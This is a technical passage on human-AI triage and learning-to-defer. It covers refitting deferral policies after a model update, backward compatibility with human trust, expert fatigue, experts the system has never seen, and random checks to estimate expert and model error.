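The team can refit the policy to the new model, train the new model to suit the old policy, or retrain both. The table gives the system loss in each case, with no limit on the share of cases the expert can take. The old model and policy had a loss of 0.0542.

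| New model | Old policy kept | Policy refitted | Model trained for old policy | Best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.5 | 0.0750 | 0.0750 | 0.0542 | 0.0425 |
| c = 1 | 0.1375 | 0.0425 | 0.0542 | 0.0425 |

Refitting the policy requires cases with both a true value and an expert answer. If the expert works alone, the old answers are still valid, so the team can run the new model on old cases and recompute the differences. It should leave out cases the new model trained on, because the model's loss on them is misleadingly low. Refitting is enough when the new model is close to the best possible on every case, or when it happens to suit the expert, as c = 1 does. Refitting achieves nothing for c = 0.5, because the optimal policy for that model is already running.

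Training the new model for the old policy requires only the true values for the cases that the policy leaves to the model. If the old model is in the model class and training finds the best model for those cases, the loss cannot rise. It also cannot fall below 0.0542 here, the lowest loss possible under the old division of work.

Retraining both the model and the policy requires true values and expert answers on the same cases. Only retraining both can get from c = 0.5 to the best pair, though alternating between them would again stop at c = 2/3 unless it started elsewhere. A team that buys a finished model can only refit the policy.

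### When the old policy is a person's habit

Sometimes nobody can refit the policy, because it consists of what people have learned about the old model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) and also described it in a shorter paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Their example is a doctor whose software predicts hospital readmissions with 95 percent accuracy. Over a year, the doctor learns to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98 percent accurate but makes errors on elderly patients.

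Online workers played a game that tested the effect. In each of 150 rounds, an AI classified an object as defective or not. The player could accept the AI's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or work out the true answer for no pay. The AI was right 80 percent of the time, so always accepting earned nothing on average. Players could profit only by learning which visible features, such as being both blue and square, went with the AI's errors.

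After 75 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose to 85 percent. For one group of players, the AI still made errors on objects with the same features as before. For another, it made errors on only a subset of the objects it used to get wrong, such as small blue squares. For a third, it made errors on objects it used to get right. This third group did worse than players whose AI was not updated, until they relearned when to trust it. Updates that introduced no new errors improved players' results.

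New errors on 1 percent of objects can cancel the benefit of the update. A player who knows exactly where the old AI fails earns 0.80 · 4 = 3.2 cents per object, and the update can raise this by at most 0.2 cents, to 3.4. But accepting a new error turns a gain of 4 cents into a loss of 16, so accepting new errors on 1 percent of objects also costs 0.2 cents per object. Bansal and colleagues chose a heavy penalty to imitate high-stakes work, and milder penalties would make new errors less costly.

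They also measured how often ordinary retraining creates such errors. Their compatibility score is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right. They trained one classifier on 200 examples and another on 5,000 to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The classifier trained on more data had a higher AUC in all six comparisons, but its compatibility with the other was only 0.40 to 0.76.

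The lowest compatibility score, 0.40, is hard to interpret. If the old classifier was right on 70 percent of patients, the new one is wrong on at least 42 percent of all patients, even though its AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77. A poor cut-off for turning probabilities into yes-or-no answers could explain part of the result, because the cut-off affects the compatibility score but not AUC.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss:

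log loss + λ · 1[old model was right] · log loss

Cases that the old model got right count 1 + λ times. Raising λ at first improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but reaching high compatibility reduced accuracy more.

An automatic triage policy doesn't need this penalty. The model's new errors on the expert's cases do no harm, and a new error on a kept case is no worse than the old error it replaces, so ordinary training on the kept cases is enough. People, unlike the policy, have to discover where the errors have moved.

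### Policies used with models they were not made for

In recent tests with language models, keeping an old policy changed accuracy by widely varying amounts. *DynamicMind* (2025) uses a router to choose how much reasoning a model does on each question. When Llama and Qwen each used the router made for the other, accuracy fell by an average of 1.68 percentage points for Llama and 2.78 for Qwen. Both lost more than 5 points on common-sense questions, but Llama gained 0.71 points on mathematics.

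In *RLCascadeRouter*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the three models that their router had chosen most often. The router reads a written description of each model and can call up to three models per question. Its average score fell from 59.3 percent to 54.0 percent after the swap. Retraining it for the new models raised the score to 60.6 percent, so the mismatch had lowered the score by 6.6 points, more than the 5.3-point drop after the swap.

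The reported averages seem to give more weight to the larger benchmarks. The unweighted average of the nine listed scores is 58.9 percent with the old router and 68.5 percent after retraining, a gain of 9.6 points. The total cost of model calls was also 2.4 times as high with the retrained router. Its training objective gave no weight to cost, so some of the gain may come from calling more models, or more expensive ones.

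*Router-R1* (2025) reports a better result. Its router also uses model descriptions, and its accuracy held steady or rose slightly when two unfamiliar models joined the pool. But adding models is an easier test than replacing them, because the router could still use every model it had trained with.

Sometimes only the threshold needs refitting. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares six small models that decide when to offer a user help. The threshold needed to keep false alarms to 2 percent differed more than threefold between models. One model lost 28 points of F1, a score out of 100 that drops with missed cases and false alarms, when it used another model's threshold. A team can reset a threshold with a modest set of labelled cases.

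Some shifts need no response. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) examines updates to language models that grade other systems' outputs. Recalibrating one updated judge raised its F1 from 0.777 to 0.833. Another judge's scores also shifted, but away from the cut-off for selecting outputs, so the shift did almost no harm. A triage policy can likewise remain valid after a large change in Δ_m(x) if the value stays on the same side of the threshold.

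If the model decides when to pass a case to a person, an update can also change that policy. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini escalate at confidence levels 38 percentage points apart. In a comparable case, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that safety monitors that read a model's internal activations often became outdated after fine-tuning but rarely after quantization, which stores the weights less precisely.

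*RADE* (2026) proposes measuring, at each update, the share of a fixed test set where the type of outcome changes, for example from "answer" to "escalate". This can reveal an unnoticed shift in the policy, but not that the policy should have shifted and didn't. In the three-group example, replacing c = 2/3 with c = 1 under the old policy changes no assignments, so the measured share is zero even though the loss rises from 0.0542 to 0.1375. *RADE* also recommends scoring correctness, which would catch this.

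Refitting takes less work if the policy estimates the model's loss and the expert's loss separately, as Raghu and colleagues did with two networks. After a model update, only the estimate of the model's loss is out of date. A policy that directly predicts the difference between the two losses has no separate estimate to replace. *Federate the Router* (2026) does something similar to separate estimation for language models. When a new model arrives, the method trains one added output for it on a tenth of each client's prompts and leaves the rest of the router unchanged.

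### An expert who changes during the day

Mou and colleagues cite a mammography study in which the specificity of 197 radiologists, the share of cancer-free scans they correctly cleared, fell from about 83 to 72 percent within a morning. A model with a specificity of 77 percent would be worse than the radiologists on cancer-free scans at the start and better a few hours later. This drop alone does not show that the radiologists became less accurate overall, because readers who call more scans suspicious may also catch more cancers.

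Mou and colleagues let the policy depend on the position k of a case in the expert's session. The optimal rule still sends a case to the expert when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the best possible classifier, but the expert's chance of being right depends on k. The best classifier stays the same throughout the session, but only if training can choose from all possible classifiers.

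When the model class is limited, the best model can change too. Suppose fatigue adds 0.15 to the expert's squared error on every group in the three-group example. The model with c = 1 should still send A and B to the expert, so refitting its policy changes nothing, and its loss is 0.155. The best model now has c = 2/3. It sends only A to the expert and has a loss of 0.092. A team could prepare both models in advance and switch between them during the day.

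Mou and colleagues tested two designs. One has a separate deferral output for each position in the session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from case to case. For each case, the network receives the image and whether the expert was right on the last case the expert handled.

In the main experiment, the system classified sequences of 50 small photographs. The simulated experts followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators. The table gives the system's accuracy in percent.

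| Method | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deferral | 90.4 | 91.5 | 93.9 |
| One output per position | 93.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| Recurrent network | 93.7 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| Recurrent network, no record of the expert's results | 93.3 | 93.6 | 94.8 |

Nearly all the gain comes from knowing the usual pattern of the session. The expert's recent record adds at most 0.36 percentage points, because the simulated expert follows the same curve in training and testing. The record matters more when the expert departs from that pattern. It added 0.58 points when annotator 454's accuracy unexpectedly dropped by 15 percentage points.

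With the annotators' actual answers, the recurrent network beat ordinary deferral by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the 0.8-point gain could be due to chance. The accuracy curves came from the same answers, so the test does not show that an annotator would tire in the same way on another day. Mou and colleagues also report gains on chest X-rays and on the tweets that Okati and colleagues used, again with simulated experts. For the X-rays, they amplified the drift to make the differences between the methods easier to see.

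### Experts the system has never seen

When a new moderator joins, the system has no record of that person's errors. *L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) groups the people in the training data by the kinds of mistakes they make, such as often confusing horses with deer. A new person labels a small set of cases with known answers (200 images in one ten-class task), and the system assigns that person to the most similar group.

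In Pitawela and colleagues' method, the person labels every case, and a model trained for that person's group combines the label with its own prediction. This isn't triage, but a triage system could use the same groups to make a provisional estimate of E[ℓ(h, y) | x] for a new expert.

Two features of the method would need to change for triage. Its groups are based on the assumption that a person's mistakes depend only on the true class, but triage requires information about which cases within a class are hard for that person. The method also rejects anyone who is more accurate than the model on the initial set, and these are often the people a triage system needs most. Rejecting them may make sense when the model's role is to correct people.

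### The answers a running system does not collect

The expert may have answered every case in the training data. Once the system is in use, the expert answers only the cases that the policy hands over, so nobody measures the expert's loss on the rest. Any estimate of that loss has to come from older data or from different cases.

This makes underrating the expert a much more persistent mistake than overrating them. If the policy overrates the expert on some kind of post, it sends those posts to the expert, and the errors become visible once someone checks them. If it underrates the expert, it keeps the posts and never receives the answers that would correct its estimate. Suppose a policy for c = 0.5 initially estimates the expert's error on group A as 0.30, when it is actually 0.05. The model's error there is 0.25, so the policy leaves A to the model. The loss stays at 0.125 instead of falling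 to 0.075, however long the system runs. Similarly, Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers cannot detect that a tired expert has recovered.

Missing answers also make it harder to refit the policy after a model update. While c = 0.5 is in use, its optimal policy sends only A to the expert. If the team then installs c = 1, it needs to know whether the expert does better on B, but the recent records contain no expert answers about B. The team can use answers from the original training data instead, but only if the expert has not changed since.

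The true values can be missing too. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model whose answers are checked only when they go to an expert, who is always right, so the model's loss on kept cases is unknown. If early reviews make the model look too accurate at some confidence level, the system stops deferring those questions and never gets the reviews that would correct the estimate. When experts are fallible and also the only source of true values, both halves of Δ_m(x) are unmeasured on the kept cases.

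### Sending a random share to the expert

A direct remedy is to send the expert a small random share of the cases the model would normally keep. Because the team knows this share, it can weight the expert's answers on those cases to correct for the sampling. If the expert sees 2 percent of kept posts, each of those answers counts as 50.

With c = 0.5, the expert is worse than the model on B and C, the groups the model keeps. Sending a random 2 percent of these posts to the expert and using the expert's answers raises the loss by 0.02 · (0.50 · 0.06 + 0.25 · 0.05) = 0.00085, about 1 percent of the total. The team can avoid this increase by recording the expert's answers but still using the model's.

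When the budget is tight, using the expert's time for such checks can still increase the loss. With c = 1 and a budget of 50 percent, for example, using one percentage point of the budget this way can raise the loss by as much as 0.0019. The team also needs a reliable true value for each checked post, which may take several more reviewers.

Random checks are slow to reveal changes in an expert's accuracy on uncommon kinds of cases. Suppose a moderator is wrong on 20 percent of posts of one kind. Estimating that rate with a standard error of 2 percentage points takes 400 answers, since √(0.2 · 0.8/400) = 0.02. If such posts are 5 percent of those the model keeps, and the expert sees a random 1 percent of kept posts, collecting 400 answers takes about 800,000 kept posts. This may be fast enough to detect that a moderator has learned a new dialect, but too slow to detect that the moderator tires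 during a shift.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses random choices to handle experts who come and go. The system usually takes the action with the highest score, but sometimes picks at random among all the labels and available experts. Under the paper's assumptions, which include linear scores, the total extra loss after T cases grows no faster than T^(2/3). The bound on average extra loss per case therefore shrinks as 1/T^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many cases. When the system picks a label at random, it sometimes gives an answer that is probably wrong, judging by its scores. A moderation team could avoid this by randomising only over who handles the post.

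Saketos and colleagues are more selective about which cases to check. For each confidence level, their method uses the lowest model accuracy that is plausible given the reviewed answers. If no answers at a level have been reviewed, the method sets the accuracy to zero, which favours sending those questions to the expert. As reviews accumulate, the estimate becomes less pessimistic and fewer questions go to the expert. The method also accounts for the queue, since each check delays other work. When the expert's accuracy is unknown instead, the equivalent would be to start with the highest plausible estimate of it.

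This method takes less expert time than uniform random checks because it stops checking once the answer is clear. But it assumes that the model's accuracy at each confidence level never changes. After a model update, the team would have to discard the old estimates and start again. The team would also miss unannounced changes, such as an expert gradually improving on posts that the model now keeps, unless it continued some random checks.
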